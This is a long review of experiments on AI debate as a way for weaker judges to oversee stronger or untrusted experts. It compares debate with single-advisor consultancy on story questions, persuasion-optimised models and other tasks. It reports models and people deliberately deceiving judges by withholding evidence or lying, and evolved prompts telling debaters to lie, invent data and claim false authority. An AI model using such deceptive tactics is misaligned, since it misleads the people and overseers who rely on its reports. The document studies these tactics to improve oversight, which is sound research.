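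Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure. Judges were overconfident, and some said they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then changed the payments to raise this threshold to 75%. A confident correct answer now earned 45 cents, abstaining earned 20 cents and a confident wrong answer cost 55 cents.

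| Incentive to abstain | Judge sees | First judgment: correct / wrong | Second judgment: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Story and snippets | 74.8% / 17.1% | 74.8% / 17.5% |
| Weak | Story, snippets and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| Strong | Story and snippets | 63.3% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| Strong | Story, snippets and arguments | 60.6% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

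In the remaining cases, the judges abstained.

The counter-arguments did little to improve judges' accuracy. Under the weak incentive, accuracy fell by 0.6 points after judges read them. Under the strong incentive, it rose by 4.1 points, but judges who never saw an argument improved by 3.4 points on their second look. The counter-arguments could therefore account for at most 0.7 points of the rise.

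An analysis of variance that excluded abstentions found no significant effect on accuracy from the arguments, the second round, the incentives or any combination of them. Under the weak incentive, arguments did seem to make judges worse, as those who read them were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. This difference was also not statistically significant, and it disappeared when judges had good reason to abstain.

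The paper reports percentages without confidence intervals or the number of judgments. The degrees of freedom in one test imply that the analysis included only 13 judges, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. But judges did slightly worse on average with the arguments, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger sample would have confirmed.

### Competing explanations

The evidence is mostly against time pressure as the reason the arguments did not help, although the 90 seconds allowed in the single-turn study was barely enough to read all the snippets and arguments in full, let alone the story. In pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, judges who saw the arguments did about equally well under each limit. In the two-turn study, judges had five minutes per judgment and the arguments still did not help. The judges' accuracy was also not close to that of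 QuALITY's unhurried readers, so there was room to improve.

Poor writing is harder to rule out. Members of the research team reread four of the stories and graded the arguments from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that they could not think of a better one. Correct arguments averaged 7.5 and incorrect ones 7.2, while correct counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and incorrect ones 7.1. The graders also found that about nine in ten counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were meant to attack. These marks are fairly good, but the graders belonged to the team that had hired the writers, and they would not have noticed that a decisive quotation was missing unless they had thought of it themselves. The writers were good at prose but may have had no practice at debating.

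Michael and colleagues first cited the lack of a real exchange in the 2022 debates to explain why their 2023 experiment had succeeded where those debates had not. The two-turn format ended after one rebuttal, and the original writers never had to defend their arguments. If a debate can always go another round, a debater who distorts the truth risks having to answer for it. Debaters who expect this may write more honest and useful arguments from the start, and judges have more reason to trust a claim that survives rebuttal.

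Later experiments cast some doubt on the idea that short debates failed to help because they had too few turns. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles and saw no measurable change. Both experiments used debates between language models, which may rebut less skilfully than people do. Neither tested debates that continue until the judge is satisfied.

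The 2022 judges also could not ask questions. Michael and colleagues report that in the New York group's later pilots, debates without questions from the judge tended to leave judges confused about basic points that nobody addressed. Honest debaters, who knew the story too well to see what the judge was missing, often stopped too soon. These were impressions from a pilot, not measurements. When Khan and colleagues later compared debates with and without questions from human judges, who could not see the story, accuracy was identical. Questions may still help in debates between people, but their absence probably does not explain the null results.

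Access to the story is a more plausible explanation. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who could skim the story may have learned more from it than from the arguments, and so gave the arguments little attention. The survey answers and reading times from the single-turn study fit this account. Access also makes an opponent less useful. A debater who quotes a line out of context risks being exposed mainly because the opponent can quote the rest, but the 2022 judges could click on the snippet and read the rest themselves.

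Some of the questions suit debate badly, which may also have made the arguments less useful. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when an answer depended on facts, writers on the correct side could point to them, while writers on the wrong side had to lie or quote selectively. When a question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both sides could make a fair case and the correct answer was only the better of the two. They suspected that such questions made reading comprehension an especially hard test. Some questions also depend on more of the text than a few short snippets can convey. When Pang and colleagues asked readers how much of the text each question required, the answer was at least a third for 26% of the hard questions.

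### What changed in 2023

Michael and colleagues found a benefit from debate the following year, but they had changed nearly every feature suspected of making the 2022 debates unhelpful. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge ask questions and decide when the debate ended, and recruited experienced competitive debaters. They also kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, which would have removed many questions with arguable answers. They warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with those from 2022.

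The baseline also changed, from the same quotations without arguments in 2022 to a single consultant who was wrong half the time in 2023. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations, so their experiment could not show whether the debaters' reasoning helped or whether two opposed readers had again just picked out the right passages. Neither they nor, later, Khan and colleagues isolated the effect of letting judges look at the story themselves, which would have required hiding the story while keeping the rest of the 2022 design.

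## Live debates between people compared with a single advisor, 2023

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment with 19 people. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team who had competed for at least a year. One was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years, and the other six were members of the research team. Everyone both debated and judged. Pay was hourly and did not depend on results, so the researchers kept leaderboards for judging, for defending correct answers and for defending wrong ones, and asked people to aim for a high average in each.

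The hidden stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote up to 250 verified characters per round, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of the text. To avoid questions that a single quote could settle, the researchers kept only those that QuALITY's untimed readers thought required more than a sentence or two of context. Judges began with little information, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

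Each quote showed its position in the story, so judges could follow the order of events and notice gaps. They used their turns to ask for the lines between two quotes or to make one debater answer the other. In consultancy, judges could see which answer the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. A dishonest consultant could not refuse to answer questions, because silence would have revealed the dishonesty.

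Under the scoring rule, log₂(p) − 0.05t, a judge who believes answer A has an 80% chance of being right can expect a score of −0.72 by reporting 80%, before the penalty for extra rounds. Reporting 99% gives an expected score of −1.34, because the judge loses 6.64 points if A is wrong, and reporting 50% gives −1. The penalty of 0.05 per extra round is small enough that even a fairly confident judge can gain by continuing. A judge who is 90% sure expects −0.47 by stopping, and one who is 92% sure expects −0.40, so a round that raises confidence from 90% to 92% improves the expected score by more than the penalty.

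### Debate against a human consultant

Between February and August 2023, the group collected 413 sessions, some with human debaters and consultants and some with GPT-4 in those roles. All the judges were human.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
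| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points when people did the arguing. A test comparing the two proportions gave p = 0.04, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 25 if the formats were equally good. With samples of this size, the data are compatible with an advantage of anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points.

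That test assumes the sessions were independent, but the same people judged repeatedly, and some stories and questions came up more than once. Michael and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that lets judges vary in skill, both overall and in particular formats. The difference was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.0487).

Some of QuALITY's official answers are debatable or wrong, so even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. After each debate, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. Judges of human debates came within 8.5 percentage points of this ceiling after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

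Debates were also shorter, lasting 68% as many rounds as consultancies, which is the basis for the claim that they were 68% of the length. But the two debaters together wrote 1,319 characters per round, compared with the consultant's 1,004, so a debate was closer to 90% of the length of a consultancy in characters. Debates used only 61% as much quotation. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with quotes.

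Judges of human debates were also better calibrated than judges of human consultancies. When they were less than 90% sure, debate judges tended to be right more often than they expected, and consultancy judges less often. At the highest confidence levels, judges were overconfident in every format. Even in human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were correct only 88% of the time.

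Consultancy looks worse by average score than by its 74% accuracy, because judges lost points for using many rounds and for some confident mistakes. A judge who answered 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every format except human debate.

### A spy and two gunrunners

One question, about the story *The Cool War*, appeared in all four formats. In the story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The judge has to decide whether Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans (the correct answer) or wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

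In the human debate, the honest debater opened with a passage in which police have arrested the Cubans with a cache of arms, and the Cubans complain that a fat little Russian framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov himself telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer, mistakenly complaining that the honest debater had not mentioned arms. The honest debater pointed out the mistake, and the judge apologised and moved to 60% for the right answer.

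The judge then asked how Pashkov could have framed anybody by selling them weapons. The honest debater quoted two more lines, which show that Pashkov took an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car for the police to find. These events come after the sale, so they explain what Pashkov was doing when he made his remark about disturbances. The dishonest debater did not contest them, and the judge ended up assigning 99% probability to the correct answer.

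In the human consultancy, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer and relied on the same remark. The judge asked what a person arguing for the other side would cite. The consultant mentioned the arrest, played it down as a tough sell, and never mentioned the planted invoice. The judge asked for a plot summary, then for the first and last 500 characters of the story, neither of which helped. After 11 speeches from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that some evidence was still hidden.

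In the GPT-4 debate, both sides kept returning to the line about disturbances. The judge called the argument circular and ended with 65% confidence in the correct answer. The GPT-4 consultant persuaded the judge to 99% confidence, but it had been assigned the correct answer to defend, so this session is not comparable to the human consultancy.

Michael and colleagues picked this example because it shows debate succeeding where consultancy fails. They also printed a consultancy in which a stubborn judge reached the correct answer. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a surgically altered body, and the consultant argued for superhuman powers. The judge noticed from the position numbers that text was missing between two quotes and insisted that the consultant supply it. According to the missing text, hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The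 judge then switched to the correct answer, which was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The researchers describe this outcome as atypical.

### Where the judges went wrong

The team reread every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. The percentages below are based on 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
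|---|---|---|
| The honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| A debater did not respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| The question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

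In another 8% of the failed debates, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the session, so nobody could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Hasty verdicts, including these and the ones judges gave after a single round, played a part in a third of the failed debates. A rule requiring one more round in these cases would be easy to add.

Michael and colleagues are hopeful about debate because of the two largest figures. They reason that a more skilful honest debater would not overlook a decisive passage, while a more skilful dishonest consultant would conceal it better. If so, debate should improve as AI systems become more capable, and consultancy should get worse.

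The figures are weaker support than they seem because they come from 11 debates and 13 consultancies, labelled by researchers who knew the format and the outcome. In both formats, about half of the errors occurred because the judge lacked a crucial piece of evidence, but only the debates included someone with a reason to supply it. Greater skill would also help the dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary debaters' skill directly.

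Debaters arguing for the correct answer sometimes lied. In one debate about whether a telepath trusts the heroine of a story, the debater with the correct answer lied about who had carried out a shooting. The opponent challenged the lie, and the judge assigned a 99% probability to the wrong answer. In their original rules, Irving and colleagues told judges to vote against anyone caught lying. The New York group dropped that rule because honest people also misread stories. It asked judges only to identify the answer the question writer had marked as correct, but they usually punished obvious lies anyway.

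### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

The version of GPT-4 used could process a whole story at once. It received the rules and two sample sessions with human debaters, but no training in debate. Judges were about as accurate with one GPT-4 consultant (80%) as with two GPT-4 debaters (78%).

GPT-4 argued badly, using at most a third of its quotation allowance on new material. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. A second debater had little to add because GPT-4 rebutted little and offered few new quotes.

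GPT-4 was also less convincing than human consultants when defending wrong answers, fooling the judge 13% of the time compared with their 40%. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story or for its view of the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong one. Judges were less accurate, at 74%, when GPT-4 was defending the correct answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges were sure of the answer once they caught the model in a clumsy lie, but remained in doubt when they didn't catch one.

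"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" treats the change from GPT-4 to human debaters as an increase in skill. With that change, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. This is desirable in a method for supervising stronger systems, since it suggests that debate becomes more useful as the experts become harder to trust.

The evidence for such a pattern is weak. Neither change is statistically significant alone, and together they widen debate's advantage over consultancy by about 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 16. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have handicapped it as a dishonest consultant regardless of how well it could argue, a possibility Michael and colleagues mention. A cleaner test would make one model gradually more persuasive and change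 nothing else, as Khan and colleagues did the following year.

### Was the result promising?

On 17 November 2023, habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the study on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. One commenter objected that the researchers would have called debate promising whatever they had found, because academic publishing rewards positive results. The commenter considered a ten-point difference with p = 0.04, the only significant accuracy difference among four conditions, close to a negative result. The commenter had not expected debate to do well, but had still expected a larger effect.

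The same New York group had published two null results on debate the year before and stated the failure in both titles, which is a good answer to the charge of bias. Two of the researchers replied in the discussion, and one wrote that they had expected a difference between human debate and human consultancy from the start and had treated it as their main comparison. This makes it reasonable not to correct for the other comparisons, although correcting for even two of them would have raised the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

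They also argued that the experiment understated what debate can do. Each debate took about two hours, so the sample had to be small. The debaters' only advantage was having read a story that takes half an hour to read, and a patient judge could question a consultant for as long as it seemed useful. They attributed most of the judges' errors in debate to carelessness. Two of the researchers had judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. More careful judges might raise accuracy in debate to 90% or more, while the errors in consultancy looked harder to prevent.

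Without the 36 debates judged by the two people with perfect records, accuracy in human debate falls to about 80%. Both had helped to design the experiment and had strong reason to concentrate, so people hired to judge may not do as well. The model that allows for differences between judges reduces this concern, but it cannot establish how a new group of judges would perform. In the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, study co-author Bowman (2023) called 84% "good but not perfect" and suggested that after months of intensive work there might be few easy gains left on QuALITY.

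The timing of the sessions also makes the comparison less certain. The researchers began collecting debates in February but did not develop the consultancy format until June, and the participants changed in between. When regular feedback sessions started, people had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant, which may have hurt the consultancy results. However, many of the judges had already practised on debates before they judged consultancies, which may have improved those results.

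High accuracy may also reflect weak lying. Michael and colleagues concede that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. One of the debates they printed as a random sample suggests that some gave up, since the dishonest debater's last speech consisted of asking the judge for a vote because it would make the debater happy. A model trained to win would presumably be more persistent.

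Later studies eased some of these doubts. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found the same ten-point gap with stronger models arguing and new human judges, who were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. But they too used QuALITY stories, and they made consultants defend wrong answers half the time, a practice that Elasky and colleagues say can make consultancy artificially weak. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael still counted the human result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but noted that it came from a single domain. Carro and colleagues have since tested debate with human judges outside that domain, with no hidden information and each participant judging only one session, and again found a gain from debate but none from consultancy.

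## Language models made more persuasive, 2024

Khan and colleagues tested how debating skill affects judges' accuracy by making the same language models progressively more persuasive. Their method of increasing persuasiveness doesn't use the correct answers, so an overseer could apply it to questions whose answers nobody can grade.

### Questions, quotes and word limits

Khan and colleagues used questions about the science-fiction stories in QuALITY. They kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the readers under time pressure had answered correctly. This left 291 questions for comparing debaters, 400 for measuring the accuracy of model judges, and 200 for human judges. No human judge saw two questions about the same story.

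Debaters put their quotations between tags, and a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It labels exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes, but with the first version of the prompt, model judges believed both kinds equally. When the researchers relabelled one side's genuine quotes as unverified, the verdicts didn't change. They rewrote the prompt until relabelling the wrong side's quotes raised accuracy and relabelling the right side's lowered it.

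Model judges also preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse, and sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. The researchers therefore asked debaters for 100 words, rejected speeches under 70 or over 150 words, and had model judges read each debate with the answers in both orders.

Before each speech, a debater writes private notes. The prompt tells it to plan its case in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Both debaters get the same instructions. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater with the wrong answer tips on deception, judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. Since accuracy can rise because a debater is bad at lying, they refined their prompts to win more debates rather than to make judges more accurate.

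In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript, while in interactive debate a human judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Consultancy had the same two forms, except that in static consultancy GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant and a person judged the resulting transcript.

### Selecting persuasive arguments

The main way to make a debater more persuasive was best-of-N sampling. The debater wrote N versions of its next speech, and a second model, which could not see the story, estimated how likely a judge would be to choose the debater's answer after reading each one. The highest-scoring version went into the debate. Because the opponent was writing its speech at the same time, the second model read a placeholder sentence in place of that speech.

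In one debate, the debater had to argue that a story's narrator does not see Ildwar Gorb as a hero. Gorb is an Earthman who poses as an alien to get a job. One version of the argument quoted the narrator's immediate suspicion of a swindle and his curt dismissal of Gorb. Another quoted him admiring Gorb's cleverness "intellectually" while refusing to believe him. The scoring model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after the first version and 95.4% after the second, so the first was used in the debate.

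The alternative was critique and refinement, in which a critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises its speech. This worked less well than choosing among drafts. For both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, a debater using the best of four drafts won 57% of its debates against the same model using the best of 16 criticisms. Critics also sometimes made demands that a debater defending a wrong answer could not meet, which led it to concede.

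Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, with different amounts of optimisation. Playing every pairing would have taken 190 matches, so they ran a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which players meet opponents with similar records. Each debater played four matches. In each match, the debaters argued all 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time, and GPT-4 Turbo judged.

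They then searched for the 20 Elo ratings that best predicted the win rates in all 40 matches, with plain Claude 2.1 fixed at zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing from 16 drafts beat plain GPT-3.5 Turbo 77% of the time. That result alone implies a 214-point lead, but the final ratings also have to fit both debaters' results against everyone else. Gains from more drafts levelled off at around 16, and GPT-4 Turbo with 16 drafts and GPT-4 Turbo with 32 were almost exactly even.

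### Accuracy with model and human judges

For the main comparison of debate and consultancy, GPT-4 Turbo argued with the best of 16 drafts.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not measured |

Without help, the model judge was guessing between two possible answers. Debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story, while consultancy closed about 13%. Weaker model judges were less accurate in debate, but the judge's strength made little difference in consultancy.

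The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, choosing those who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well. They did not select for accuracy, because an overseer without an answer key could not do so. The final test produced 953 judgments on 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy in both the static form (p = 0.001) and the interactive form (p = 0.048).

The test had only 47 questions, so a few unusual ones could sway the result. But the team had run seven smaller trials on other questions while refining its methods, and debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. The gain over unaided judges is less exact because their 60% accuracy was measured on a separate set of 24 questions.

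Human judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and in debate they were somewhat underconfident. Some of this underconfidence may come from the answer form, which capped confidence at 95%. An overseer could use these ratings to decide which verdicts to trust. In static debate, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident as a judge. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, with more than 98% confidence both times.

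Combining the verdicts of six people and giving more weight to more confident verdicts raised accuracy in debate to up to 98%. Each person had read a separately generated debate on the question, so combining their verdicts may have cancelled out debaters' mistakes as well as judges'.

Khan and colleagues also read all 161 sessions in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The New York group had found the same two weaknesses in 2023, though less often. The experiments with optimised models tested that group's prediction that skill helps debate and harms consultancy.

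### When persuasiveness helps the judge

Optimising a model for persuasiveness can make it better at defending wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model has an Elo rating of 1,050 when it defends right answers and 1,000 when it defends wrong ones. The table shows three ways optimisation could raise its average rating by 100 points. Judge accuracy is the predicted share of debates between two copies of the model in which the right answer wins.

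| | Rating with right answers | Rating with wrong answers | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 1,050 | 1,000 | 57% |
| Honest side gains more | 1,200 | 1,050 | 70% |
| Both sides gain equally | 1,150 | 1,100 | 57% |
| Dishonest side gains more | 1,100 | 1,150 | 43% |

The model becomes equally persuasive overall in all three cases, so only an experiment can show which one applies.

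On QuALITY, the honest side gained more from greater persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues found that models had higher ratings when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. They then had each model debate a copy of itself on the 400 questions held back from the tournament. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating for each of three model judges. By the Elo formula, the 76% accuracy in the main comparison corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the right answer.

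In consultancy the slope ran the other way, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Part of this is arithmetic. Let c be how often a consultant with the right answer convinces the judge, and d how often a consultant with the wrong answer does. Then

win rate = (c + d) / 2,

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − d) / 2 = ½ + c − win rate.

Since c cannot exceed 100%, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 150% minus the consultant's win rate. The judge can be at most 70% accurate if the consultant wins 80% of the time, and is 50% accurate if the consultant always wins.

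In a small replication, an ordinary model came close to this limit. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions, using GPT-4 Turbo without any optimisation. Consultants convinced the judge 97.5% of the time when they were right and 67.5% of the time when they were wrong. Their win rate was therefore 82.5%, and the judge's accuracy was 65% (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, an arithmetic slip). The highest accuracy possible at that win rate is 67.5%. Consultants with right answers had almost no room to improve, so further gains in persuasiveness would have had to come almost entirely from wrong answers. Judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate and 40% unaided.

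Khan and colleagues suggest a related cause, which is that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so optimisation had more room to improve their defence of wrong answers. The harm is still real, because an overseer who relies on one persuasive advisor cannot tell whether it is defending a right answer or a wrong one. Debate does not have the same limit on improvement, because a model debating a copy of itself wins half its debates however persuasive it becomes.

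Khan and colleagues did not establish why the honest side gained more in debate. The most likely reason is that optimised debaters used more and longer verified quotes. Writing 16 drafts gives an honest debater more chances to include the decisive passage, while a dishonest debater usually has no such passage to find. If this explanation is right, the finding depends heavily on the quote checker.

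### How far the finding reaches

To see what the quotes contributed, Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4 Turbo could use only quotes, only its own arguments, or both. Model judges did worst with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie freely. They did best with quotes alone, so adding arguments to the quotes helped the wrong side. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2022. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on the quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it.

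Much of debate's advantage here may therefore come from two opposing debaters choosing passages that they cannot fake. That could still be useful wherever debaters can point to checkable evidence, such as experimental data or the output of a program. The result is weaker evidence about disputes that depend on a long chain of reasoning, or on knowledge that a model cannot cite.

Khan and colleagues had tried debate on other tasks before settling on QuALITY. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, with nothing hidden from the judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten standard question sets. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, Claude 2 did no better than it did alone. They blamed the weaker judge's poor reasoning and recommended trying again with later models. They reported these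 failures in an appendix, while the paper's title states the QuALITY result without qualification. Later work also found limits to this result. In *inference only debate experiments using math problems*, more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate, and Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that debate with nothing hidden mostly did not help weaker model judges.

The accuracy figures also depend on the two debaters being equally strong. In one tournament match, GPT-3.5 Turbo with eight drafts faced GPT-4 Turbo with 32 and won only 18% of the debates, averaged over both sides. It can have won at most 36% of the debates in which it had the right answer, even if it lost all the others, so the judge did worse than chance when GPT-3.5 Turbo defended the truth. Playing a model against its own copy avoids such gross mismatches, but the copies would still be unequal on a topic where the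 model argues more persuasively for wrong answers than for right ones.

Arguments that persuade a model may not persuade people. Human judges were less accurate with Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (−60) as debaters than with GPT-4 Turbo (141), which fits the main finding. But their accuracy was about the same for the two lower-rated models, even though the rating gap between those models was more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. The benefit also depended on optimising for the judge, since accuracy rose less clearly with persuasiveness when a different model selected the drafts.

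All the debaters had been trained with RLHF, which encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. This supports the idea that lying is harder, but it also means that the advantage goes to the position the model believes, which would mislead the judge when the model is mistaken. Best-of-N also applies less pressure than training, which can teach a model new tactics instead of selecting among those it already has. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later examined the same relationship in trained debaters.

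### Strategies evolved for persuasion or for truth

When the answers are known, debaters can be rewarded directly for accuracy instead of for persuasion. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards on QuALITY in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They left the model unchanged and evolved the written strategy in its prompt.

The study began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these strategies competed in tournaments. After each tournament, the worse half of each family was removed and a model wrote new strategies based on the remaining ones. This continued for 20 generations. One family, made up of deliberately bad tactics, evolved in reverse as a check that selection worked.

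Under the persuasion reward, a strategy rose in the rankings by winning debates. Under the truth reward, two strategies formed a team: they still defended opposite answers, but both scored when the judge chose correctly, with scores adjusted for the question's difficulty. The researchers used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used this model family for the debaters, the judge and the writer of new strategies.

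Their main measure was the generalisation gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on an equal number of new questions. A large positive gap means strategies fitted the old questions and worked less well on new ones. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for the 15 top-rated strategies or teams, with persuasion first and truth second.

| Questions in each set | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
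|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

The gap was smaller for persuasion in 10 of the 12 conditions, by up to 13.9 points. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions.

The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The largest difference comes from sets of three questions, where one question changes accuracy by 33 points. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 strategies, so they do not account for chance in which questions were drawn. With 100 questions, the differences shrink to between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and one of the three favours truth.

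A small gap between accuracy on old and new questions can also occur when accuracy is low, since strategies that learned little from the old questions would lose little accuracy on new ones. The truth reward often produced higher accuracy during evolution. The more useful finding is that the persuasion reward, which uses no answer key, frequently matched or exceeded the truth reward's accuracy on new questions.

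The study also reproduced Khan and colleagues' central result in one condition, which used the smallest model and ten questions. Strategies with higher persuasion ratings led to more accurate judges on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. Including the deliberately bad family of strategies probably strengthened the correlation, because those strategies were poor on both measures.

In one evolutionary run with the smallest model and 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The first deceptive prompts included instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", and later ones included instructions to pose as the leading authority and claim that experts agreed. Judges had no quote checker, so they could not tell invented quotations from real ones. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion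 alone, and suggest also rewarding truth wherever answers are known.

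## Weak model judges across many tasks, including images

By early 2024, nearly all the evidence for debate came from questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind added questions about other hidden texts, "closed" questions with no text to hide, and questions about images. They used language models in every role and drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

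| Group | Task | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | Questions about long stories |
| Hidden text | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden text | GPQA with explanations | Graduate-level science; only the debaters see an expert's explanation of the answer |
| Closed | GPQA | The same kind of science questions, with no explanation for anyone |
| Closed | MMLU | School and college subjects |
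| Closed | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Closed | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles |
| Closed | GSM8K | School maths problems, answered with short computer programs |
| Images | MMMU | College-level questions about pictures and diagrams |

Every question had two possible answers. If a dataset offered more, the researchers generally kept the correct one and picked a wrong one at random. A random wrong answer may be easier to rule out than the tempting ones in the QuALITY studies, which would make the unaided judge harder to beat.

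In one of the maths problems, Joy reads 8 pages of a book in 20 minutes, and the question is how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The two answers are short Python programs, and the judge has to say which computes the right number. A good enough judge can work through both programs alone, so debaters can help only by making a mistake easier to see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so on the image task the judge was the same model as the debaters and saw the same picture.

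Debates lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. Each debater wrote four drafts of every speech, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. Each question also had two consultancies, one for each answer, in which the judge questioned the advisor between rounds.

### Results with assigned answers

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all three groups, but the evidence is weakest for images. Kenton and colleagues say in their main text that consultancy was significantly worse on images, but they say in an appendix that the image task was the only group where the difference did not have a low p-value.

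The comparison with an unaided judge depended on the task and the judge.

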